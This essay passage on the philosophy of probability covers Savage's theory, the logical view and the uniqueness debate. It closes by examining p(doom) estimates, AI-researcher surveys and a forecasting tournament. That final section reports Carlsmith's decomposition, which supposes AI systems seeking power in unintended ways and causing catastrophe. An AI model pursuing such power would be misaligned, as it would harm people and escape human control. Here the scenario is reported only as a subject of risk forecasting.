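Ramsey would have judged the fifth gardener by results. If four seeds in five germinate, he would have called the habit that leaves her 16 per cent confident a bad one, and her belief unreasonable. De Finetti would agree that the proportion of good seeds is a fact about the sack, and might say he would be far more confident than she is. But he denied that the proportion makes her degree of belief wrong.

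Ramsey and de Finetti also disagreed about chance. Ramsey allowed for chances, which he thought we get from a theory of the world with its laws. De Finetti meant his theorem to make them unnecessary. A follower of de Finetti would say that physicists give a radium atom an even chance of decaying within about 1,600 years because they regard the atoms as exchangeable and have seen a great many decay. Most physicists probably think that they regard the atoms as exchangeable because each atom has the same chance of decaying, but de Finetti would say that this only restates their opinion.

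Zappia reports that de Finetti wrote an essay on the Cambridge probabilists in 1938 without knowing Ramsey's work. The essay treated Keynes largely as an ally, because de Finetti thought he and Keynes agreed about induction, though not about whether probability was objective. His first reference to Ramsey, whose name he spelt "Ramsay", seems to date from 1952.

### Acts, states and consequences

Savage based his theory mainly on de Finetti's, but wanted a better definition of "more probable". De Finetti had sometimes treated the phrase as intuitively clear and at other times defined it by bets for money, which Savage thought required either tiny stakes or the assumption that every extra pound is worth the same. Savage instead started, like Ramsey, from choices between options of any kind.

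Savage's best-known illustration is an omelette. Your wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and you have to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. A *state* is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. Here the two states are that the sixth egg is good and that it is rotten. A *consequence* is anything that may happen to you, and an *act* assigns a consequence to each state. The figures in brackets show how much someone might value each consequence, and are not Savage's.

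| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette (10) | No omelette, five good eggs wasted (0) |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash (9) | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted (7.5) | Five-egg omelette (8) |

Savage assumed only that people have preferences between acts, not that they have such figures or probabilities. He imposed postulates on those preferences, one of which is that you can rank all acts without going round in a circle. He could not prove that a circle is irrational, but when he noticed that he preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt the same discomfort as when he noticed a contradiction in his beliefs.

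Another postulate comes from what Savage called the *sure-thing principle*. A businessman is considering whether to buy a property just before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew that the Democrat would, so he should buy now. Formally, suppose that two acts have the same consequences as each other whenever an event B does not happen. Replacing those consequences with others that both acts share must not change your preference between the acts.

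### How a prize defines "more probable"

Savage next imagined a man who is about to open two eggs, one brown and one white. We promise to exchange both eggs for good ones in any case, so that he has no reason to care about the eggs themselves, and we offer him a dollar if the egg he picks turns out to be good. If he picks the brown egg, he considers it more probable that the brown egg is good than that the white one is.

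On Savage's definition, A is more probable than B for someone if she would rather receive a prize if A happens than the same prize if B happens. For the definition to work, her choice must not depend on what the prize is, so Savage made this a postulate. He also had to assume that at least one prize is worth having.

These comparisons yield only an order. To obtain numbers, Savage assumed that we can divide the world into events so improbable that adding any one of them to B would not reverse a preference for A over B. He thought that a long enough series of coin tosses would provide them. Suppose someone considers all 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses equally probable. If she would rather receive a prize if France becomes a monarchy within ten years than if any of ten given sequences occurs, but would prefer eleven sequences to the monarchy, her probability for a French monarchy lies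 between 10/1,024 and 11/1,024, or about 1 per cent. More tosses would narrow the range.

Savage's theorem states that if a person's preferences satisfy all seven of his postulates, there is exactly one set of probabilities P, and a scale of value U, such that she always prefers the act with the greater expected value. For an act that has consequence cᵢ if event Aᵢ happens, this is

P(A₁) × U(c₁) + … + P(Aₙ) × U(cₙ)

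Only the zero and unit of U are arbitrary. With the values in the table, someone whose probability that the egg is rotten is less than 1/8 breaks it into the bowl. Between 1/8 and 0.6 she uses a saucer, and above 0.6 she throws the egg away.

### A prize worth the same in every state

The theorem yields a single set of probabilities only because Savage assumes that each consequence has the same value in every state. In 1971 the Israeli economist Robert Aumann wrote to him about a case in which this assumption fails. A man loves his wife, who needs a dangerous operation that he thinks she has an even chance of surviving. Money would mean little to him if she died, so he would rather win £100 if she survives than if a coin lands heads. Savage's definition then implies that the man considers her survival more probable than heads.

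Suppose he gives her a 1/2 chance of surviving, and the £100 is worth 3 to him if she lives and 1 if she dies. A prize of £100 on her survival is then worth 1/2 × 3 to him, and the same prize on her death is worth 1/2 × 1. He would prefer the first prize just as strongly if he valued the money equally either way and gave her a 3/4 chance of surviving, so we can't tell from his choices which description is correct.

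Savage had discussed a milder case. Someone going on a picnic must choose between buying a swimsuit and a tennis racket, and would change her mind if she learned that there would be no water nearby. Savage replied that the consequences are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a hot beach with a new racket while the others swim, rather than the swimsuit itself. He held that these consequences have the same value wherever the picnic is.

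This rescues the assumption but creates another problem, because Savage's theory requires acts that produce the same consequence in every state. If the consequence is a refreshing swim, one of these acts must provide the swim even in states where there is no water. In Aumann's case, an act would have to give the man £100 and a living wife in the state in which she dies. Ramsey's experimenter, who has the power of the Almighty, could offer such acts.

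### Savage's case against the necessary view

Savage divided views of probability into three kinds. He called the logical view of Keynes and Carnap *necessary*, and he called his own view and de Finetti's *personalistic*. On *objectivistic* views, the third kind, probability applies only to repeatable events, such as tosses of a penny, and we can learn its value only by observing repetitions.

Savage complained that the objectivistic views held by most statisticians of his time make it meaningless to say that France will very probably not become a monarchy within the next ten years. *On rereading Savage* (2021) argues similarly that people bet on particular elections, so they must have probabilities that are not long-run frequencies. It then concludes from differences in people's beliefs and temperaments that these probabilities are subjective. The first step is persuasive against a pure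 frequency theory, but the second would not worry Keynes, since people can disagree about a question that has only one right answer.

Savage criticized the necessary view more briefly and more cautiously than de Finetti had. He thought that we ultimately want a way to choose between acts, and that looking for degrees of implication between propositions was a roundabout way to find one. He did not believe that reasonable people with the same tastes and information always act alike, but admitted that he had "no strong argument" for his pessimism. He also pointed out that Keynes, after long and careful work, was not fully satisfied with his own theory, and that Carnap regarded his own as only a step towards a satisfactory one.

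In his most substantial objection, Savage took puzzles like the one about the two face-down cards as a reason to doubt that anyone's knowledge of a matter divides neatly into propositions she knows and propositions about which she knows nothing. If it does not, there may be no proposition h to serve as the evidence in Keynes's relation. This extends Ramsey's point that nobody can say what evidence the coin's probability of 1/2 is relative to. But the objection is weaker when we stipulate the evidence, as with Tex.

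None of this rules out a necessary view. Savage described such a view as an extreme form of personalism, with so many requirements of consistency that they leave nothing to individual judgement. He promised to welcome any further requirement as acceptable as his own. He was thus a personalist partly because nobody had found enough requirements to eliminate individual judgement, whereas de Finetti thought that no conceivable criterion could eliminate it.

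### Difficulties that Savage admitted

Someone can use the theory to find out that her opinions conflict, but not to decide which of them to change. Suppose she considers all 32 possible results of five coin tosses equally probable, but also thinks that four or more heads is more probable than heads on the first two tosses. If the results are equally probable, those probabilities are 6/32 and 8/32, so she has contradicted herself. Most of us would give up the comparison, because we are surer that the results are equally probable. Savage could find no way to express in his theory that someone is surer of one probability than of another.

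Assigning probabilities to probabilities makes no difference to how a person bets, as Max Woodbury pointed out to Savage. Someone who is 50 per cent confident that the right figure for an event is 0.2 and 50 per cent confident that it is 0.4 can average the two and bet as if her probability were 0.3.

Vagueness troubled Savage as well. His postulates imply that he could determine his probability that the next president would be a Democrat to any number of decimal places, and he plainly could not. He did not think the inexactness of physical theories excused his own, because his was meant as a standard of consistency for the person using it, not as a set of predictions. He had considered letting some acts be incomparable, much as Keynes let some probabilities be, but guessed that this would prove "a blind alley". In the 1972 edition he mentioned the tempting alternative of representing an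 unsure person by a set of probability distributions instead of one.

In 1961 the American economist Daniel Ellsberg showed how vagueness can lead people to violate the sure-thing principle. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on drawing red than black, because they know how many red balls there are. They would also rather bet on "black or yellow", which covers exactly 60 balls, than on "red or yellow". But both bets in the second pair pay if the ball is yellow, and otherwise they match the first pair. Savage's theory therefore implies that these people consider red both more and less probable than black. Some of them keep their preferences after hearing this, and it isn't obvious that they are making a mistake.

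Like Ramsey's laws, Savage's postulates require people to know every logical truth, including every digit of π. De Finetti allowed people to be uncertain about calculations, and he was more optimistic than Savage that a theory of probability could cover this uncertainty. Savage doubted that a fully formal theory could.

### When opinions merge

Personalists have proved more general results about agreement than the gardeners' case. Savage considered a person who is choosing between several hypotheses on the basis of repeated observations. Suppose an urn holds either 60 per cent white balls or 40 per cent, and we draw balls one at a time and put them back. A white ball multiplies the odds in favour of the 60 per cent urn by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a black ball divides them by 1.5. If the urn is the 60 per cent one, 100 draws will typically produce about 60 white balls and 40 black, and so multiply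 the odds by

1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,325

Someone who gave that urn a probability of 1/1,000 at the start now gives it 77 per cent, and someone who started at 1/2 now gives it over 99.9 per cent. After another 100 draws like these, both are above 99.9 per cent.

The same reasoning applies whenever the hypotheses give different probabilities to the possible observations. If a hypothesis is true, the logarithm of the factor multiplying its odds is positive on average, so by the law of large numbers its odds almost certainly grow without limit. Savage's proof requires that the person gave the true hypothesis a prior above zero, and that on each hypothesis the observations are independent and have the same probabilities every time. Under these conditions, two people will come to agree if they also assign each observation the same probability on each hypothesis.

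The American statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins removed the requirement of independence in 1962. Suppose Ann and Ben watch the same endless series of observations, and Ben gives positive probability to every event concerning the series that Ann does. Ann must then be certain that his forecasts of everything still to come will get as close as you like to hers and stay there. The condition includes events that depend on the whole series, so it is not enough for Ann and Ben to consider the same finite sequences possible. If Ann is sure that a coin has a fixed 0.5 chance of heads and Ben is sure that the chance is fixed at 0.6, both consider every finite sequence of tosses possible. But Ben gives zero probability to a long-run proportion of 0.5, which Ann considers certain, so the condition fails and they will never agree.

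Their proof also assumes that probabilities add up over infinitely many alternatives. De Finetti and Savage both declined to require this for coherence. They wanted to allow someone, for instance, to give every whole number the same probability of being picked at random, which can only be zero. Personalists who rely on the theorem therefore have to assume more than coherence.

We can infer little from these results about how soon people will agree. Savage acknowledged that for most programmes of observation fixed in advance, however large, some pairs of people with moderate opinions can't be expected to come close to agreeing. He also described the outcome as similar opinions rather than identical ones.

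An event that can happen only once, such as a restoration of the French monarchy within the next ten years, has no series of repetitions to observe. Two historians who look to other countries may choose different reference classes, one grouping France with European countries that restored a king after a revolution and the other with long-established republics. De Finetti thought all such groupings were conventions, because a man's death is equally the death of a lawyer, an Italian and a forty-year-old. New evidence may not bring the historians to agree either. If a royalist wins a by-election, one may think the win much more likely if a restoration is coming, while the other regards it as an ordinary protest vote.

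Shared records can still lead the historians to agree on parts of the question, such as how far opinion polls usually err. Coherence limits how each of them combines those parts, but it allows one to keep a probability of 1 per cent and the other a probability of 20 per cent until the ten years are over.

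## Why the logical view lost ground and what its defenders now claim

Savage's theory lets the two historians keep disagreeing about a French restoration as long as each is coherent. Economists usually trace this tolerance to Ramsey. In what Gerrard calls the Standard View, Ramsey criticised Keynes's logical relations, proposed bets as a way to measure belief, and so began the work that Savage completed. But Ramsey's essay persuaded hardly anyone for almost twenty years after it came out in 1931, which doesn't fit the further claim that personalism won because Ramsey refuted Keynes.

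### How Ramsey's essay was received

Russell reviewed Ramsey's posthumous collection twice. He admired the mathematics but found the essay on probability "less penetrating than his work on mathematical logic", and in the second review he called the attempt to identify probability with partial belief unsatisfactory. Harold Jeffreys, who was developing his own logical approach at Cambridge, treated Ramsey as having followed Thomas Bayes and added little. Jeffreys wrote in 1934 that he did not understand the statement that a prior probability is subjective. Keynes thought more highly of Ramsey's papers on taxation and saving, and called the collection's material on probability fragmentary.

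Nagel had doubts about Ramsey's psychology, but his 1939 book on probability gave Ramsey more attention and had a delayed effect. Zappia quotes a 1961 letter in which Savage told de Finetti that he had come across "two or three references to people called subjectivists" in Nagel's book. These apparently led him to read de Finetti first and Ramsey later. Savage added that he had seen how to combine utility and probability in one theory "before I had seen Ramsey's papers", but he acknowledged that Ramsey had anticipated him in the whole matter.

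Recognition of Ramsey's theory came quickly once it started. In 1950 Good listed it beside those of Keynes and Jeffreys as a distinct type. The American economist Kenneth Arrow mentioned Ramsey only in passing in a working paper of November 1950, but in the 1951 published version he credited Ramsey with opening a "new stage", in which economists derive probabilities from assumptions about behaviour. In 1954 Jacob Marschak, a former director of the Cowles Commission, a mathematical economics research centre, introduced the label "Ramsey Norm" for maximising expected utility with personal probabilities. In his book of the same year, Savage observed that Ramsey's essay, though now much appreciated, seemed to have had relatively little influence.

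Ramsey's criticism of Keynes cannot have done much to bring about personalism, because Savage had the theory before he read the criticism, and his main opponents in statistics were frequentists, not followers of Keynes. The logical view also survived the criticism. Carnap published his largest defence of it, *Logical Foundations of Probability*, in 1950.

### A number for every uncertainty

Economists had a practical reason to welcome Savage. In the eighteenth century Daniel Bernoulli had proposed that people should choose whatever has the greatest expected utility, but the Victorian economists William Stanley Jevons and Alfred Marshall rejected the rule because they saw no way to separate the value of a prize from the pleasure or displeasure of gambling for it. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern revived the rule by deriving it from axioms about preference. Their result assumed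 that the probabilities were given, as they are in a lottery, but a manufacturer deciding whether to build a factory has no given probabilities. The American economist Frank Knight had argued in 1921 that profit comes from decisions for which nobody has numerical probabilities.

Suppose the factory will gain £3 million if demand holds up and lose £1 million if it doesn't. If p is the probability that demand holds up, the expected gain in millions is

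3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1

so the factory is worth building if p is greater than 1/4. On Keynes's theory, the evidence may give continued demand a probability that is neither greater than, less than nor equal to 1/4, and then the calculation has no result. Keynes accepted that expected utility did not apply in such cases, but he offered no other rule. On Savage's theory, every coherent manufacturer has a number for p, so economists could treat the factory in the same way as a lottery ticket. Marschak had told a conference in Paris in 1952 that Ramsey's version of the subjective approach was the "easiest to present to economists".

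A theory's convenience is no evidence that it is true. Knight and Keynes may have been right that the manufacturer has no definite degree of belief in continued demand. If so, the number that Savage's axioms attribute to him describes someone with more definite beliefs than his.

Philosophers probably lost confidence in the logical view more because it failed to fix prior probabilities than for reasons of convenience. In 1950 Carnap hoped to work out how strongly one sentence supports another from their form alone, much as logicians check a proof. An example from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman shows why this can't work. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and somebody examines it before the year 2100, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The step from "all examined emeralds are green" to "an emerald first examined in 2101 will be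 green" has the same form as the step from "all examined emeralds are grue" to "an emerald first examined in 2101 will be grue". But a grue emerald first examined in 2101 would be blue. If form alone determined support, our observations would therefore support the prediction that the emerald will be blue as strongly as the prediction that it will be green.

Most current defenders of the logical view conclude that support depends on what sentences mean, not only on their form. That seems right, but it means giving up the hope of a mechanical rule, because someone has to judge that green is a better guide than grue. Carnap had conceded something similar in 1952, when he left the choice of λ open. Personalists never promised such a rule, so a statistician could state her own prior and begin her analysis.

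The trouble with priors was a better reason for leaving the logical view than Ramsey's report that he could not perceive probability relations. Ramsey had predicted this trouble when he doubted that anyone could state purely logical conditions for the principle of indifference. In economics, the wish for a usable number probably had more influence than either objection. Arrow and Marschak praised Ramsey for showing how to derive probabilities from choices, and a reader can accept that contribution without taking a view on whether evidence supports conclusions objectively.

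### Three claims that people run together

"The evidence fixes the probability" can mean any of the following:

- There are objective facts about how strongly a body of evidence supports a conclusion.
- The strength of support always has an exact numerical value.
- A body of evidence permits only one rational degree of belief in the conclusion.

Keynes claimed that support is objective and denied that it always has a number. Apart from his remarks on human powers, he also seems to have thought that people with the same evidence should believe a conclusion to the same degree. Carnap's 1952 methods give exact numbers but leave people free to choose between methods. One can also consistently hold that evidence permits only one attitude and that this attitude is inexact. Perhaps, given the high barometer and the black clouds, everyone should be undecided about rain over the whole range from 0.3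 to 0.6, and a person who settled on 0.45 would be going beyond the evidence.

An objection to exact values may not count against the objectivity of evidential support. For example, the puzzle about density and specific volume casts doubt on exact values but not on every comparison. Hedden (2020) focuses on objectivity in *A defense of objectivism about evidential support*, arguing that how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis does not depend on a person's language or on what she values in a theory. He needs this claim because he thinks that what you ought to believe now depends only on your present evidence, not on the opinions you started with.

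### Degrees of support instead of degrees of belief

Climenhaga (2023), in *Epistemic probabilities are degrees of support, not degrees of (rational) belief*, defends objective support by looking at how people calculate. A man draws a white ball from an urn of three balls and puts it back. Only then does he learn that somebody had tossed a coin to choose between an urn with one white ball and an urn with two. He wants the probability that his is the urn with one, and applies Bayes' rule:

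(1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3) = 1/3

The answer is clearly correct. The 1/3 and 2/3 on the left are the probabilities of drawing white from each urn. Climenhaga concludes that they measure how strongly one proposition supports another, which doesn't change when somebody learns something. They can't be the man's present degrees of belief that he drew a white ball, because he saw the ball and is certain it was white. If he replaced both figures with 1, he would get the wrong answer, 1/2. They can't be his earlier degrees of belief either, because he had never considered these two urns.

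A personalist may answer that they are the degrees of belief the man *would* have had before the draw if he had thought about the urns. Climenhaga therefore imagines Ernest, who is placed in a large urn at birth and pulled out holding a white ball. This is the first thing Ernest ever learns. Years later he hears about the coin and the two possible urns, and does the same calculation just as correctly, even though he had no degrees of belief before he learned about the ball.

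Ernest could still ask how confident he would be that some other baby would come out with a white ball, and treat his own case the same way. This looks like a workable reply for a personalist, though it requires a further judgement that the two cases should be treated alike. Climenhaga could say that this judgement is correct because the urn's contents are equally relevant to both babies. The example is a problem for anyone who thinks the figures in Bayes' rule are just measures of a person's actual confidence, but a more careful personalist can probably accommodate it.

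Climenhaga claims less about support than Keynes did. He leaves open whether it always has an exact value, and even whether people can know it without experience. The degree to which B supports A might be the frequency with which propositions like A are true when propositions like B are. Ramsey's proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome would then count as a degree of support, although he denied that there were probability relations. Climenhaga infers only that, if Ramsey was right that no logical relation between two propositions is a degree of probability, support is not logical in Ramsey's sense.

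Climenhaga also allows for several rules connecting support with belief. Under the most lenient, there are many measures of support and a person may follow whichever she likes. A stricter rule requires her to keep to the measure she has followed in the past, and a still stricter one assigns each person a single measure of her own. Under the strictest, there is one measure for everybody. The most lenient rule poses a problem for Keynes's side. If every coherent set of probabilities counted as a measure of support, the rule would require only coherence, and de Finetti could follow it without changing any of his opinions. Objective support therefore restricts belief only if something limits the number of measures.

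Timothy Williamson's theory of evidential probability is less permissive. On this theory, a person's evidence is everything she knows, and a single measure of how plausible hypotheses are before any investigation determines how far that evidence supports each one.

### Roger White's argument from arbitrariness

Philosophers call the claim that a body of evidence permits only one rational degree of belief in a proposition the *uniqueness thesis*. *Permissivists* deny it, and so hold that in at least some cases two people with the same evidence can rationally differ. Both sides also argue about plain belief, where the options are to believe something, disbelieve it or withhold judgement. The American philosopher Roger White started most of the current debate in 2005 with an argument about plain belief. Applied to a juror, it runs as follows:

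1. Suppose that the juror's evidence permits her to believe that the defendant is guilty and equally permits her to believe that he is innocent, and that she knows this.
2. Nothing in her evidence then favours the belief she arrives at over the opposite one.
3. So, as far as she can tell, weighing the evidence is no more likely to lead her to the truth than swallowing a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random.
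4. It is not rational to keep a belief that she considers no more reliable than the effect of such a pill.
5. So her evidence does not permit both beliefs after all.

In *On "Epistemic Permissiveness"* (2012), Brueckner and Bundy reconstruct White's arguments in detail and hold that they fail. Thomas Kelly, a permissivist, accepts that the arguments may succeed for one person but denies that they extend to two. The juror can't regard guilt and innocence as equally good conclusions and then pick one, but she and another juror might each rationally regard a different conclusion as better.

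Dogramaci and Horowitz (2016), in *An Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support*, try to close that gap. They argue that we encourage rationality in other people because, if all rational people draw the same conclusions from the same evidence, each of us can rely on the others' conclusions as if we had examined their evidence ourselves. But any shared rule would provide this benefit, just as drivers are safer when they all keep to the same side of the road, whichever side it is. The benefit therefore doesn't show that one rule is correct.

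### Simplicity and the risk of error

The most common reply to White is that people reason by different standards. Jackson's examples in *Permissivist Evidentialism* include how much someone values simplicity in a theory and how they balance gaining truths against avoiding errors.

Simplicity can affect degrees of belief through the prior. Suppose two geologists compare a simple theory of some tremors with a complicated one, and the records are three times as probable on the complicated theory. A geologist who values simplicity highly may start at 9 to 1 in favour of the simple theory and end at 9 to 3, or 75 per cent confidence in it. A colleague who starts at even odds ends at 1 to 3, or 25 per cent. They agree about how strongly the records favour the complicated theory, and each can explain her conclusion by her own standards, so neither has to regard her own conclusion as arbitrary.

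The balance between truth and error goes back to the American philosopher William James, who pointed out in 1896 that someone determined never to be wrong would believe very little. If a true belief is worth 1, a false one costs k and withholding judgement is worth 0, a person who is confident of something to degree c gains on average by believing it when

c > k/(1 + k)

With k = 1 she should believe whatever she considers more likely than not, and with k = 4 only what she is more than 80 per cent sure of. If two jurors are both 70 per cent confident of guilt but have different values of k, one may therefore believe it while the other withholds judgement. Their degrees of belief are still the same, so the example is compatible with the uniqueness thesis about degrees.

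Richard Pettigrew has extended the idea of risk to degrees of belief themselves. A common measure of error is the square of the distance between a degree of belief and the truth, which counts as 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. A degree of belief of 1/2 has an error of 0.25 in either case. A degree of 0.1 has an error of 0.01 if the proposition is false and 0.81 if it is true. Before seeing any evidence, someone who wants to avoid a large error may start at 1/2 while a bolder person starts at 0.1, and the two will then draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

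White can ask why anyone should have one set of standards and not another. Miriam Schoenfield, who defends the reply from standards, concedes that a permissivist has no independent reason to think that her own standards lead to the truth more often than the alternatives. Robert Simpson objects that this only moves the arbitrariness from the belief to the standards. Jackson accepts that some choice is arbitrary but denies that this makes it irrational, just as it is reasonable to grab an orange when a banana would have done as well. But both fruits are good to eat, while guilt and innocence can't both be true. Jackson answers that evidence is a fallible guide and may support two incompatible beliefs equally well. If so, it is hard to see what is wrong with withholding judgement, as Richard Feldman, who gave the uniqueness thesis its name, advises.

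### Where a permitted range would end

Permissivists about degrees of belief usually think that the evidence permits a range, say from 0.3 to 0.7, and forbids everything outside it. Sophie Horowitz argued in 2014 that such a range does not fit the idea that we value rationality because it promotes accuracy. By the measure of error above, someone who believes a proposition to degree 0.3 expects her own error to be 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. She expects an error of 0.22 from a degree of belief of 0.2 and 0.37 from one of 0.7. She therefore expects the forbidden 0.2 to be much more accurate than the permitted 0.7, and she seems to have little reason to care whether other people stay within the range.

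Ginger Schultheis added in 2018 that nobody knows exactly where the range of permitted degrees of belief ends. A person whose degree of belief is near the edge can't be sure that it is permitted, though she may be sure that one nearer the middle is. It then seems irrational for her to stay near the edge, so the edge was not part of the range.

Forrester (2023), in *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support*, asks permissivists to explain why evidence that permits degrees of belief from 0.6 to 0.8 forbids one very slightly above 0.8. Permissivists often say that some evidence is too thin or too mixed to determine a single degree of belief. Forrester replies that the same evidence apparently determines two exact boundaries, so it is odd that it cannot determine one exact point. He considers the answer that the boundaries are vague or unknowable, and rejects it.

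His point about information is a good argument against sharp boundaries. The general demand for an explanation is less damaging, because believers in uniqueness also divide degrees of belief into permitted and forbidden ones. If they permit only 0.7, they must explain what is wrong with 0.71. They can do this for a draw from an urn, but nobody has done it for a murder trial.

*Extreme Permissivism Revisited* calls permissivism about degrees of belief "extremely popular" among epistemologists. It also explains why permissivism about plain belief is bolder. If we should believe only what we consider highly probable, evidence that permits both belief and disbelief must permit very different degrees of belief. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, the evidence would have to permit both 0.8 and 0.2.

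Jackson (2026), in *The Case for Epistemic Options*, a draft chapter of a book in progress, takes the bolder view that such cases are common. In one example, you are deciding whether to invest in a new company. It is growing fast and experienced investors have joined, but its market is crowded, some of the growth figures may be inflated, and advisers you trust disagree. Jackson thinks you could rationally believe that the company will succeed, believe that it will fail, or withhold judgement. She expects the same freedom wherever the evidence mixes statistics, testimony and competing accounts of events, as with elections, climate projections and the future of AI. She also argues that people often reason by looking for the best explanation, and that several explanations may be equally good.

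Jackson considers arguments from risk too weak for her purpose. She cites Quanbeck and Worsnip, who argued in 2025 that one person may sometimes choose between the bold option of believing and the cautious option of suspending judgement. But no attitude to risk could permit the same person to choose between believing and disbelieving, since those options are equally risky. Her own argument depends heavily on the examples, and she acknowledges that some readers will not share her reaction to all of them. A believer in uniqueness can say that an investor with that evidence should be about 50 per cent confident, or undecided over some range around 50 per cent, and that the difficulty of weighing the evidence justifies doubt rather than a choice of what to believe.

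## How far people with the same evidence agree on p(doom)

Philosophers can stipulate what evidence an imaginary juror or investor has. Ramsey's argument from disagreement, however, relied on a claim that real people agree very little about how strongly evidence supports a conclusion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists a p(doom) below 0.01 per cent for the computer scientist Yann LeCun and one of 99.9 per cent for another computer scientist, Roman Yampolskiy. This difference supports Ramsey's claim only if the two men are judging the same proposition on the same evidence.

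### What a fair comparison requires

To test Ramsey's claim fairly, a researcher would have to ask everyone about the same event and time span. The respondents would also need the same evidence, because Keynes expected people with different evidence to arrive at different probabilities. And they would need time to reason, since a hurried answer may be a mistake they would correct after more thought.

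Researchers can't give people exactly the same evidence. They can assign the same reading and let people hear each other's arguments, but an engineer can't pass on everything she has learned in twenty years of building software. Differences in background knowledge may therefore explain some of the disagreement in any study.

Robert Aumann proved a theorem that helps to interpret such studies. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* states it, rational people with the same priors must arrive at the same probability if their rationality and their probabilities are common knowledge among them. So if two rational people have openly compared their figures and still disagree, their priors differ. A personalist would not be surprised by this, but on the logical view, two people who began with the same background evidence should have had the same prior, so at least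 one of them has misjudged it.

### What the public figures refer to

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives a 10 to 25 per cent chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said in 2023 that there was a 20 per cent probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes both men. Neither phrase specifies extinction or a date, so someone could accept Amodei's figure and still think extinction this century very unlikely.

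*The AI Risk Spectrum* also lists the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate of over 95 per cent. It says that all the figures are subjective, because nobody has access to an "objective" probability of AI doom, but that they are still important for policy. Hinton calls such numbers gut feelings.

Some people can say more than that about where their figure comes from. Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict events, sets out how the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied four probabilities for the period up to 2070:

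- 65 per cent that it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems of a highly capable, strategic kind
- 80 per cent that there are then strong incentives to build and use them
- 40 per cent that systems which never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems which do, but which still look attractive to use
- 65 per cent that some systems in use then seek power with very large effects, such as a trillion dollars of damage

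The product, about 14 per cent, is the probability of serious trouble. Carlsmith's figure for an existential catastrophe by 2070 was lower, at 5 per cent.

Calculations like this let people see where they disagree, but they also magnify small disagreements. Someone who accepts all four steps but is 10 percentage points more pessimistic about each gets a product of 25 per cent, while someone 10 points more optimistic about each gets 6 per cent. Few people could say why the evidence supports answering the third question with 40 per cent rather than 50.

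### Surveys that fix the question

Surveys can at least give everyone the same question. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. In one question, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). These figures imply a wide spread, since half of the answers were 5 per cent or less and the other half must have averaged at least 27 per cent.

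The organisers, a group called AI Impacts, randomly assigned respondents one of three versions of the question, so that differences between versions would reflect the wording and not the people. One version added a limit of a hundred years. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answer was 5 or 10 per cent for each version. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that the proportion of respondents who gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 37.8 to 51.4 per cent. Wording matters, but it can't explain why some researchers gave answers many times higher than others who read the same question.

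Who answers seems to matter more. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of the question beforehand. The median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, about ten times the researchers' median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggests several reasons: the audience had chosen to come, they picked a range instead of writing a number, the question had an extra parenthesis, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the researchers' survey. People who already fear an AI catastrophe are more likely to attend an event about it, so the comparison shows little about what people conclude from the same evidence.

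*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting the same survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Language models are trained on human writing, which includes many p(doom) figures, so their answers may reflect what people commonly write rather than an independent assessment of the evidence.

None of these surveys gave people the same evidence or much time to think. A researcher who works on image recognition may never have read an argument that AI could cause extinction, and may have answered "5%" after a few seconds' thought.

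### Four months in a tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute gave people more time in 2022. From June to October, 169 forecasters took part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for good ones. Hadshar gives these medians for the period up to 2100:

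| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' median forecast for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', even though both groups had precise definitions and a deadline. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. They think this would be puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially about the distant future, where forecasts won't soon be tested. As support, they note that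 the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

That fits their explanation but isn't strong evidence for it. Someone who reasons perfectly might also expect little to happen for ten years and a disaster after fifty. The misjudgement of other people's opinions is stronger evidence because it is definitely an error, though it is an error about colleagues rather than AI.

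Because the institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, it rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would say about the later dates. Among the fifth of each group who did this best, the median probability of extinction was 0.088 per cent for superforecasters and 0.24 per cent for AI experts, much closer together than the medians for the full groups. But that fifth included only five AI experts, and people who are good at guessing what others think may also be more willing to adjust their own forecasts to match.

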